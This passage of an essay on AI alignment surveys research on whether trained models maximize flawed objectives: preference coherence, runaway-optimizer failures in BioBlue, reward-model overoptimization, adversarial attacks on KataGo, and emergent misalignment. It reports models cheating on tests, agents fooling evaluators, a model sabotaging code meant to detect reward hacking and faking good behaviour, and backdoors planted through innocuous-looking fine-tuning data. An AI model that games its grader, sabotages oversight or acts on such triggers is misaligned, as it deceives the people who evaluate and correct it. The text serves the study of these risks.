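where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits all the answers, the closer the model comes to having one consistent scale of value.

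The fit improved as models grew. Circular preferences, like those about fruit in Grace's example, became rare. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. The value these models placed on a gamble also came closer to the average value of its possible results.

A model can do all of this without searching for the outcome it ranks highest. Similarly, a person can rank 500 holidays consistently and still go every year to a campsite they didn't rank first. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing maximization when they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models gave their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time. This suggests that the ranking has some influence on a model's answers, but a strict maximizer would give the top option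 every time. The questions also concern a few familiar options, while premise 3 is about unfamiliar ones.

Other researchers doubt that stated preferences are stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) disputes the assumption that a model's cultural values stay the same when someone rewords the questions without changing their meaning. It cites earlier work in which small changes in wording shifted the answers by more than the preferences themselves differed. These criticisms concern surveys of cultural values, not the 500 outcomes, but they apply to any method of inferring a model's values from its answers.

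Mazeika and colleagues guard against order effects by presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always picked the first option would therefore appear indifferent. But averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is when it acts. Suppose a model values one outcome 0.5 more than another, and each wording of the question shifts the difference at random, with a standard deviation of 1. With a single wording, the model chooses its preferred outcome about 69% of the time. If researchers average over 25 independent wordings, they will identify the preferred outcome more than 99% of the time.

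Both sides could therefore be right. A model may have a consistent ranking on average and still make inconsistent choices, because it answers only one wording of a question at a time. Mazeika and colleagues infer from many paired choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that it may deny this preference when asked directly. A fixed maximizer might produce this pattern by lying about its values, but a model with different habits for different kinds of question would produce it without deceit.

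### Keeping two quantities in balance

Maximizing is the wrong strategy for some tasks. For example, a person with diabetes who takes insulin needs the right amount, and taking more and more would be fatal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four simple text tasks of this sort, with ten runs of 100 steps on each task. After every step, the model could read its results and a reward that reflected the need for balance.

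Both models largely succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target. With two quantities, they often did well at first and then pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began raising one too much, and by step 98 it was 229 units above its target. In another run, the model had already overshot one target by 287 units at step 28. It then began increasing the dose by 5 almost every time, from 10 up to 325, and finished 10,978 units above the target. The other quantity stayed within a few units of its target.

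In another task, the model had to divide ten units at each step between two goods with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it gave all ten units to one good. It ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about the need for balance improved performance considerably but didn't eliminate the failures. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini divided the units 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and then repeated 0–10 until the end.

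Pihlakas and Kuriakose think that models may fall back on maximizing a single quantity without limit when they become confused. They suggest that this could come from reinforcement learning, where more is better by default. They also suggest a different explanation, which they call self-imitation, in which the model continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the current situation.

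Self-imitation seems to fit these runs better. In the balancing tasks with targets, overfeeding lowered the reward the model could see, so neither a maximizer of that reward nor a score-chaser would have kept doing it. Doses that rise by 5 and splits that change by one unit at a time look like number sequences that the model continued, though it might instead have mistaken the quantity itself for the score. In a renewable-resource task, GPT-4o mini kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units even when the supply was at its highest and it could have taken more.

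A language model that keeps escalating because it is continuing a pattern can resemble a runaway maximizer, even if it is not searching for a better outcome. It could also be just as harmful. An insulin pump that kept raising the dose because it was repeating a pattern would kill its user, just as one designed to maximize insulin would.

The study is small, and both models were modest even in 2025. Pihlakas and Kuriakose meant to illustrate kinds of failure, so they picked striking runs and gave no overall failure rates. Their later account with Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, describes neglect more cautiously, reporting that models only sometimes neglected one of the two targets and that one run neglected both. A follow-up, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes a way to find out when and why models collapse into maximizing a single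 quantity.

Pihlakas and colleagues also quote the summary of Vending-Bench, a test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which models run a simulated vending machine for a long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. In these runs, the models seem to have lost habits of good management rather than pursued profit too hard.

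### The first reply and the effect of more training

The evidence suggests that current models do not maximize one fixed objective. Their choices vary with the wording of a question, they often drift during long runs, and agents that cheat to raise their score may also give up their own score to help others. Turner's picture of many influences triggered by context describes this behavior better than a single ranking does.

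But premise 3 requires only strong selection, not a fixed objective, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident selected very strongly for ways to fool an evaluator. They habitually searched for the kind of flaw Turner expected a well-trained agent to leave alone. The reply is therefore much less reassuring about agents that face hard, scored tasks than about models that answer ordinary questions.

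These studies can't show whether more reinforcement learning moves models towards maximizing, because none compares versions of a model that differ only in the amount of that training. The indirect evidence is mixed. The reasoning models that Hägele and colleagues tested had been trained with reinforcement learning and still became less coherent over long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way, but many other things about it are also new, so the cheating may have another cause. The two findings are compatible, since a model may persistently try to raise its score and still get different results each time.

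Turner's own account of reward gives a reason to expect more score-chasing. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, rewarding a successful cheat during training strengthens thoughts about how to cheat. As tasks get harder, fewer honest attempts succeed, so a larger share of the rewards may go to dishonest ones. This would not happen with a grader that the model could not fool. The prediction applies to training on hard tasks with imperfect graders, not to reinforcement learning in general, and it does not settle whether learning to cheat on tests also makes a model misbehave elsewhere.

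Wijk and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May 2026, two months before the break-in. Training could therefore have rewarded some of this behaviour, but their investigation did not cover whether it did. Later models may be harder to judge. METR warns that if they show far fewer signs of misconduct, it could be because they have learned to avoid detection.

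## The view that learned concepts extend sensibly to new cases

The second reply disputes premise 2. Networks learn complicated concepts remarkably well, so a goal built from such concepts might stay sensible in situations that training never covered. If it did, even an agent that searches as hard as the ones in the Hugging Face incident would do little damage, because its goal would contain no large errors for it to find.

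### Boredom and noses

Grace starts with Yudkowsky's example of a mind that has nearly every human value but no sense of boredom. She thinks people make this mistake when they write values down from memory, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. When Yudkowsky's essay appeared in 2009, writing values down may have seemed closer to how developers would give them to an AI. Developers now train networks on examples, and such networks hardly ever leave out a nose. Grace points to a website of computer-generated portraits of people who don't exist. Almost none are obviously wrong, although she once saw one made of neon green goo.

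Grace uses *d* for the distance between the values developers want a system to have and the values it learns. The limited number of training examples increases *d*. Training might also increase it by accidentally producing a system with quite different aims, which understands its situation and pretends to share its developers' values until it is free to act. Grace accepts that *d* could then be arbitrarily large, but otherwise she expects it to be very small. People also learn much of what they value from examples, so a trained system might differ from people about as much as they differ from one another, and developers could shrink the difference with more data.

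She also finds it hard to say what a disastrous near miss would look like. The system might value a slightly different concept of justice, or give satisfaction a little too much weight compared with joy. It might take people's inaction as a sign that they want nothing to change, and crush any attempt at improvement.

That last possibility is already rather bad, and the warehouse agent that fakes its camera feeds may be another such case. Whether more data would remove such an error depends on how often it shows up in the data. Suppose two goals differ in one situation out of 10,000. With 1,000 training examples, the chance that at least one distinguishes the two goals is only 9.5%. With 100,000 examples, it is 99.995%. Grace's optimism about data is therefore reasonable for rare mistakes that raters would recognize, but not for mistakes they would approve, like the faked feeds.

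### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, was unimpressed by the portraits: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He granted that AI can work out what a face is, but thought that if someone asked for the most face-like thing possible, the result would not look much like a human face.

One reader thought this was confused. The network that makes the portraits is a *generator*, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. Each number follows a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The reader gave this list to StyleGAN2-ADA, a well-known generator, and got a normal face. Another reader pointed out that the most probable list need not produce the most probable image, but expected a more careful test to give the same result.

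Soares's defenders answered that neither of these is the image he meant. Someone who wants an excellent essay isn't looking for the most probable essay, which might be one word repeated to the end of the page. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row, because any tails would make the sequence less likely. Yet hardly anyone who tossed the coin would ever see that sequence.

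Defenders said that Soares's remark was about a *discriminator*, a second network that some developers train alongside the generator. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated images, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator accepts as real. An agent that optimizes for faces would look for the image that the discriminator rates highest, which might be a bizarre pattern. One defender predicted this but admitted that they hadn't tried it. The same person predicted that the faces would become strange if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator. Developers do something similar when they train a language model against a fixed reward model.

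Grace's supporters replied that nobody searches for a portrait program's highest-scoring image unless they want something horrifying, since developers can get normal faces by drawing samples. Her critics think developers will have to search for high scores on harder tasks. A generator learns to produce things like its examples, and there are no examples of superhuman performance for it to imitate. To go beyond what people can do, developers would probably optimize against some learned judge, and current judges don't withstand this. One participant mentioned a hint of the problem in *diffusion planners*, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a plan. When developers use a second network to push the plan towards higher ratings, pushing harder raises the ratings but makes the plans less realistic.

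Quantilization puts sampling and searching on one scale. Drawing one sample from a generator is like quantilizing with *q* = 100%, because it discards nothing. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples is roughly like *q* = 0.1%. The critics are right that pure imitation provides no examples of steps beyond human ability, but a system could still outperform people by taking familiar steps faster and with fewer lapses. How far developers have to move from sampling toward searching depends on the task, as it did for premise 3.

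Turner's point about candy and neurons suggests a different answer to Soares. A picture made to excite the face-recognizing part of a person's brain as strongly as possible would probably look monstrous too, but people still recognize their friends and don't spend their lives looking for that picture.

### Who can check the answer

Both sides of the dispute came to recognize that people judge faces more reliably than values. People judge faces almost perfectly, since a picture that looks like a face to everyone is a picture of a face. But a plan can look good to everyone and still be terrible. A network trained on people's judgements of plans may therefore learn their mistakes along with their values, and the people checking its work would make the same mistakes.

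Rare failures also matter more when a system acts in the world. If a portrait generator has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unrecognizable image, there is a 63% chance that it will do so at least once in a million images. That failure does little harm, and the developers can add it to the training data. A system that runs a power grid or designs a virus might fail at the same rate, but a single bad decision could do damage that can't be undone, even if the system performs well on average.

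One of Grace's critics asked whether anybody would let a portrait network's learned concept of a face guide an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. Probably nobody would, but this shows only that people haven't ruled out a large error, not that there is one.

### Knowing and caring

A portrait generator can work without having a goal, whereas the goal in premise 1 has to govern what an agent does. *AI is easy to control* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2023) addressed this by arguing that human values are easy for AI to learn. Soares (2023) replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that nobody had doubted AI could work out what people want, but he doubted that it would care.

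Like Turner, Soares points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without making it people's goal. The people who invented contraception understood where children come from but wanted other things. Soares expects an AI's motives to match people's wishes under the narrow conditions of training, then to diverge from them as its abilities and circumstances change. He imagines an AI trained to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might reason, as von Neumann would have in its place, that it is clearly not human and should find out what it really wants before helping anyone.

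Pope answered in the comments that Soares, who said he had only skimmed the essay, had missed its point, which was about the order in which a network learns things. Pope argued that human values are easy to learn, adopt and connect to decisions, so as AI becomes more capable, it should become aligned before it becomes able to destroy civilization. He also rejected the comparison with evolution, because he thinks the outcomes of evolution depend on details that machine learning doesn't share. Another reader objected that the essay's examples, judging moral questions and discovering simple moral rules, were examples of understanding.

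Carlsmith makes a more modest version of the case. Evolution couldn't have made people care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model, however, learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from a vast amount of human writing, long before developers finish shaping its behaviour. He grants that a system can know these concepts without being motivated by them, but thinks their early presence makes it more likely that they will structure its motives. He also complains that pessimists often count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence and ignore good behaviour. This is fair, though good behaviour counts as evidence only in situations where a system with worse motives would have behaved differently.

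Those who expect an AI's motives to go wrong develop Yudkowsky's point that experience corrects beliefs but not goals. Faulty reasoning that makes someone worse at chemistry will probably make them worse at economics too, while indifference to other people need not make them worse at either. They add that skills support one another, so an agent with half the skills it needs has a reason to acquire the rest, whereas an agent with half of human values has no similar reason to acquire the others. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of π, and has worked out that its developers reward it for making diamonds, will make diamonds in training just as diligently as an AI that loves diamonds.

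A critic of this argument replied that training corrects whatever developers choose to test. If half the tests are about good conduct, bad conduct lowers the score as much as false beliefs do. The corrections also become finer as the system improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will lose marks for refusing to lie to save someone from a murderer, and will learn the exception.

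The two sides seem to be describing different stages, with the critic describing training and the argument describing what happens afterwards. Suppose a tour guide trains in Lisbon under a supervisor who corrects both her street directions and her habit of steering visitors into shops that pay her a commission. She stops steering them, either because she has come to care about the visitors or because the supervisor is watching. Later she works alone in Porto. She will soon find out if her directions there are wrong, but if she still wants the commission, nothing about Porto will change that. Training can therefore correct motives as well as beliefs, as the critic says, but after training only beliefs continue to be corrected by experience. Learning human values early and easily would help only if training also made those values the reason for the good behaviour. Training can also spread bad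 motives beyond the cases it covers, as in *emergent misalignment*, where a language model trained on one narrow kind of misconduct misbehaves elsewhere.

### Cats and instructions

Carlsmith doubts that an AI's concepts need to match people's closely. He compares the AI to image classifiers, which have long been vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, images altered, often imperceptibly, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier may mislabel a picture that any child would recognize as a cat, so it evidently doesn't recognize cats the way people do. Yet Carlsmith thinks classifiers are reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike those they trained on.

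He then compares two tasks. In one, a system receives a set of pictures, identifies those that contain cats and chooses one. In the other, it receives a set of options, identifies those that fit a common-sense reading of its instructions and chooses one. If developers can train a system to do the first task well on unfamiliar pictures, he sees no obvious reason why the second should be very different. He assumes that the training data are accurate and that the system isn't deliberately behaving well to mislead its developers. He also says that an AI able to destroy the world would have to meet a far higher standard than an image program.

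The risk of a wrong choice depends heavily on how the agent chooses among the options it accepts. Suppose an agent has a million options, of which 100,000 fit its instructions. It recognizes all of these but also wrongly accepts nine of the other 900,000. If it picks an accepted option at random, its chance of choosing a wrong one is about 0.009%. Now suppose it is told to make money and picks the most profitable option it accepts. If profit is unrelated to whether an option fits the instructions, the risk is still about 0.009%. But options that cut corners are often more profitable. If the nine wrongly accepted options are more profitable than all the other accepted ones, the agent is certain to choose one of the nine, even though its classifier is as accurate as before.

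The comparison therefore works well when the agent has no reason to prefer the options it misjudges, but badly when the instructions forbid something that would help with the task. The nearest unblocked neighbour causes trouble in the same situation. Image programs seldom face this problem in ordinary use, because the photographer usually wants the program to be right.

### When people have no settled verdict

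In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith questions whether there is a right answer for the learned concept to match, as the debate so far has assumed. He treats much of philosophy as an attempt to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers propose a general account of, say, knowledge or right action, compare it with their intuitions about odd cases, and revise one or the other until the two fit. An AI that meets new situations will have to do something similar.

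Carlsmith thinks there may be no single correct way to extend people's existing moral practice to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Even people who start with the same values might refine them differently and reach different verdicts. They could still care a great deal that an AI extends the values in *their* way, without being able to explain what that way is.

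This complicates premise 2, because an error is a difference between a score and a true value. If careful people would end up valuing a state anywhere between 2 and 7, a score of 6 can't be called a large error, and no amount of training could make the score exactly right. Defenders of the original argument need to point to states that the agent rates highly but nearly everyone would condemn on reflection. Most of the disasters they describe, such as a warehouse burning behind a fake video, meet this condition.

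Carlsmith expects many borderline cases to matter little. Someone who values life may not know whether a pattern that copies itself inside a computer is alive, but whatever makes the case doubtful may also make it less important. He also rejects the idea, which he finds in Yudkowsky's early work, that every concept in an AI's instructions must withstand unlimited optimization. Yudkowsky had suggested that people couldn't even build an AI that maximizes paperclips, because it would make borderline objects that they wouldn't call paperclips. Carlsmith replies that a concept has to withstand only the optimization that a given AI will apply to it. An AI that tries to act honestly puts less pressure on the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

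Manipulation is Carlsmith's main exception. People disagree about whether an emotional speech manipulates its audience, and nobody has had to decide what counts as manipulation when one party can predict the other's every reaction. Asking people may not help, because if an AI can predict which wording of the question will get a yes and which will get a no, it determines the answer by choosing the wording. Carlsmith still thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems systematically manipulated humanity. He believes that very capable AI will *know* how people would extend the concept on reflection, and that the harder part is getting it to apply the concept that way. A commenter added that human evaluations are unsafe targets for superhuman optimization.

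### Tests with unfamiliar inputs

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which networks' predictions tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This contradicts the common belief that networks make wild and confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

The constant was usually close to the best single guess that a network could make without looking at the input. If *L* measures the penalty for a wrong prediction and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the correct answers in the training data, this guess is the value of *c* that minimizes

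(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*c*, *y*ᵢ).

A weather forecaster whose instruments have all broken does the same thing by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning, knowing that it rains on three days out of ten.

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The test sets included blurred or noisy photographs, as well as sketches and artistic renditions of objects that appeared only in photographs in the training data. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small network to distinguish it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the two were indistinguishable, and a score of 1 meant the small network could always tell them apart. As this score rose, the main networks' predictions moved closer to the constant. The trend held for several network designs and three ways of penalizing errors.

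In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer of a network multiplies the signal it receives by learned weights and adds fixed numbers called *biases*. After training, the weights respond mostly to a small set of directions that matter for familiar data. An unfamiliar input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal fades from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. They observed this fading in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, and proved a related result for a simplified type of network.

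They also showed that the drift can make a system cautious. In one task, a network could name the object in a picture or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0, so answering was better than abstaining only when confidence was above 80%. With ten equally common objects, a blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. One network learned to predict the score for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. As pictures became noisier, its predictions approached −3.5 for each object and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. A standard classifier, which had learned only to name the most likely object, never abstained.

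If a learned goal behaved like the first network, the million plans would be much less dangerous. The ten bad plans would score near the average of 5 instead of 50, and even an agent that searched all million would prefer an ordinary plan worth nearly 10. But the agent can still choose a plan with an average score when the alternatives are poor. Suppose developers trained the scorer mainly on successful plans, with an average score of 8, and then gave the agent a task so hard that no ordinary plan scored above 6. A plan too strange for the scorer to assess would get about 8, so the agent would choose it.

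Kang and colleagues don't claim that the drift always happens. They tested fairly small networks on recognition tasks and did not study agents that plan over many steps. They also report that adversarial inputs are an exception, and their explanation helps show why. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, on average only a thousandth of a random direction's squared length lies along any given direction. Random novelty therefore tends to miss the few directions that a network responds to strongly, but someone looking for a strong response can aim for them.

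### Tests with inputs found by search

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when the selection uses the learned score itself. They needed a true value that they could measure as often as they liked, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones, either by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score or by using reinforcement learning.

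Plotting both scores against the amount of optimization gives two curves. The smaller model's score keeps rising. The large model's score rises with it at first, then levels off and falls. Gao and his co-authors measured optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original (this *d* has nothing to do with Grace's). They found that simple formulas fitted the large model's score well, measured from its starting level:

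- for keeping the best of several answers, *d*(α − β*d*);
- for reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β ln *d*).

α describes how quickly optimization helps at the start, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For the best of *n* answers, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table applies the first formula to the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

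| Answers compared | Distance *d* | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

With these values, the gain disappears at about 24 million answers. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more optimization before the decline. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, did not measurably improve the large model's score at a given distance.

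This is overoptimization of a learned score, and simply picking the highest-scoring answer was enough to produce it. It is a mild case, because the decline is gradual, unlike the collapse that heavy-tailed errors can produce, and a bad answer is only a poor piece of text. The large reward model was also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment could not have revealed any flaw it shared with the smaller models that learned from it. Language models have changed a great deal since 2022, but searches still find flaws in scores, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests showed.

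Go provides a starker case. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a fixed copy of it, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that this opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. The opponent is otherwise weak enough that human amateurs can beat it. Its main trick is to get KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then quietly surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. A strong human player learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

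Tom Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was to train KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the trick, the second was to alternate many times between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and the third was to change the type of network inside the program. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

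Go is a very favourable setting for this view, because the rules define winning exactly and KataGo had learned from an enormous number of games against itself. KataGo still had a large error in positions that strong players rarely create, so its record against them didn't reveal it. However, KataGo got into trouble when another player was searching for its mistakes. KataGo itself wasn't looking for them. Like Turner's value-child, it was pursuing its aim, in this case by searching for good moves.

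A language model trained against a fixed reward model can end up in that opponent's position, even if it doesn't understand that it is exploiting anything.

### Novelty and search

"Atypical" covers both states that are merely unfamiliar and states that a search selected for their high scores, and the results differ sharply between the two.

| Evidence | Where the atypical inputs come from | Result |
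|---|---|---|
| Generated portraits | Random samples resembling the training data | Almost always normal faces |
| Kang and colleagues | Noise, sketches and other changes made without regard to the network's output | Predictions drift towards a constant |
| Gao, Schulman and Hilton | Selection by the learned score | Score keeps rising while quality eventually falls |
| Attacks on KataGo | An opponent trained to win | A superhuman program loses to a weak player |

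The portraits barely test premise 2 because they stay close to the training data. Kang and colleagues provide better support for the reply, since they tested networks on unfamiliar inputs and found that the outputs usually became less decisive instead of confidently wrong. The other two results support premise 2 for states that a search selects. They also suggest that repairing one error at a time may not be enough, although the evidence on repairs comes from a single game.

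An agent at work would meet both kinds of new situation. Some arise independently of its plans, as when a household robot encounters its first flood. Others arise because the agent chose a plan that scored well, and its concepts are most likely to have failed in these. The reply about learned concepts is therefore strongest for an agent that searches little or draws its plans from familiar sources, and it offers little reassurance about one that searches widely for high scores.

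## How language models' trained behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations

KataGo and the reward models were each trained for one narrow task. Training a language model affects its behaviour on every subject, so researchers can train it on one kind of task and then see how it behaves on a very different one.

Some people read the results as showing that models extend patterns a person would recognize, though sometimes the wrong ones. Similarly, a new clerk whose boss tells him to pad an expense claim might conclude that the whole firm is dishonest and start stealing stationery. Others read the results as showing that models extend their training in ways nobody would predict, as if the clerk had padded the claim and then started speaking in rhyme.

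### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* several language models, meaning that they trained the finished models further on a small dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards the models also misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), they praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

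Researchers usually have another model judge the answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, used the eight questions plus 48 others, had GPT-4o score every answer, and counted those with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control is more revealing because it changed only the apparent intention behind the code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

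*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared when a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers during reinforcement learning. Because a reward carries far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that training activated a pattern the model already contained.

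They looked for the pattern with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and strengthened each in the original GPT-4o. Ten strongly affected misalignment. One of them, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Some of the retrained o3-mini models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy".

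Other groups have found the effect less dependable. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models trained on a mix of bad advice and ordinary chat became significantly misaligned, at 18%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after seeing very few good examples. Most of this recovery came from a difference in answer length, and once the researchers equalized the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes a good deal when a different judge scores the same answers. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the existence of the effect is much better supported, since even these more sceptical groups could produce it.

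### Old birds and a dictator

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) reported similarly broad generalization from training data that, unlike the insecure code, looks harmless. After being trained to use outdated names for bird species, a model began to act as if it were in the nineteenth century, citing the telegraph as a recent invention.

Another dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. No single answer was enough to identify him. All 90 questions included the same unusual formatting instruction. Without this instruction, GPT-4.1 still called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. With it, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

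A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In an *inductive* backdoor, the training data contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and the model infers both. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set and the character is a killer, it adopted murderous goals. The inference is easy to follow afterwards for anyone who knows both films, but hardly anyone checking the training data for danger would have predicted it.

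### Cheating in training, with and without permission

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data for its effect. The original argument concerns well-meaning developers who train on a flawed score. A November 2025 study from Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, comes closer to that case. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked, taken from Anthropic's own training.

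The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals and fake good behaviour. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training in chat made it behave well there, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the model cheated as much as before, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Similarly, a child whose parents teach her to bluff at cards can learn to bluff without concluding that lying is fine. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that because the prompt already makes the bad behaviour likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

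In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently repeated the experiment with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They replaced the tests in 103 programming problems with incorrect ones and told the model about ways to cheat. They then measured misalignment with ten scores, which covered behaviours such as blackmail to stop a monitoring system and framing a colleague. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.36 in runs that learned to cheat, and clearly lower in runs that didn't. With an inoculation prompt, the cheating models scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

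They also tried giving the permission in advance, by training the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then approved of reward hacking in interviews and held to this view when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. Its stated view of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how cheating would affect its other behaviour. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

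Other results are mixed. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and saw no broad misalignment, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased. Rewarding a model for cheating can damage its behaviour in other situations, but how much seems to depend on the model and the training.

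### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Developers who discover emergent misalignment can try seemingly easy remedies, such as diluting the bad data with good data or training the model on good data afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that such remedies work on the standard questions, then changed the questions to resemble the bad training data.

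One dataset consisted of recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and all the other dishes were safe. For the insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes | 0% when bored on a road trip | 8.7% when bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
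| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code written for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The third row is the most encouraging, since good training afterwards removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even with the cue. The last row changes how we should interpret the original control, because the teaching data did have an effect, though GPT-4o barely showed it.

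Inoculation prompts can become cues themselves. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) instructing the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the Hitler persona when the model was tested without a system prompt. When they restored the prompt, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. Some models also did so when instructed *never* to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied greatly between runs. With an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, the rate was 0% in some runs and 90% in others.

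This problem was weaker when the model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had learned from its own answers, and 21.6% of the time when it had learned from a different model's.

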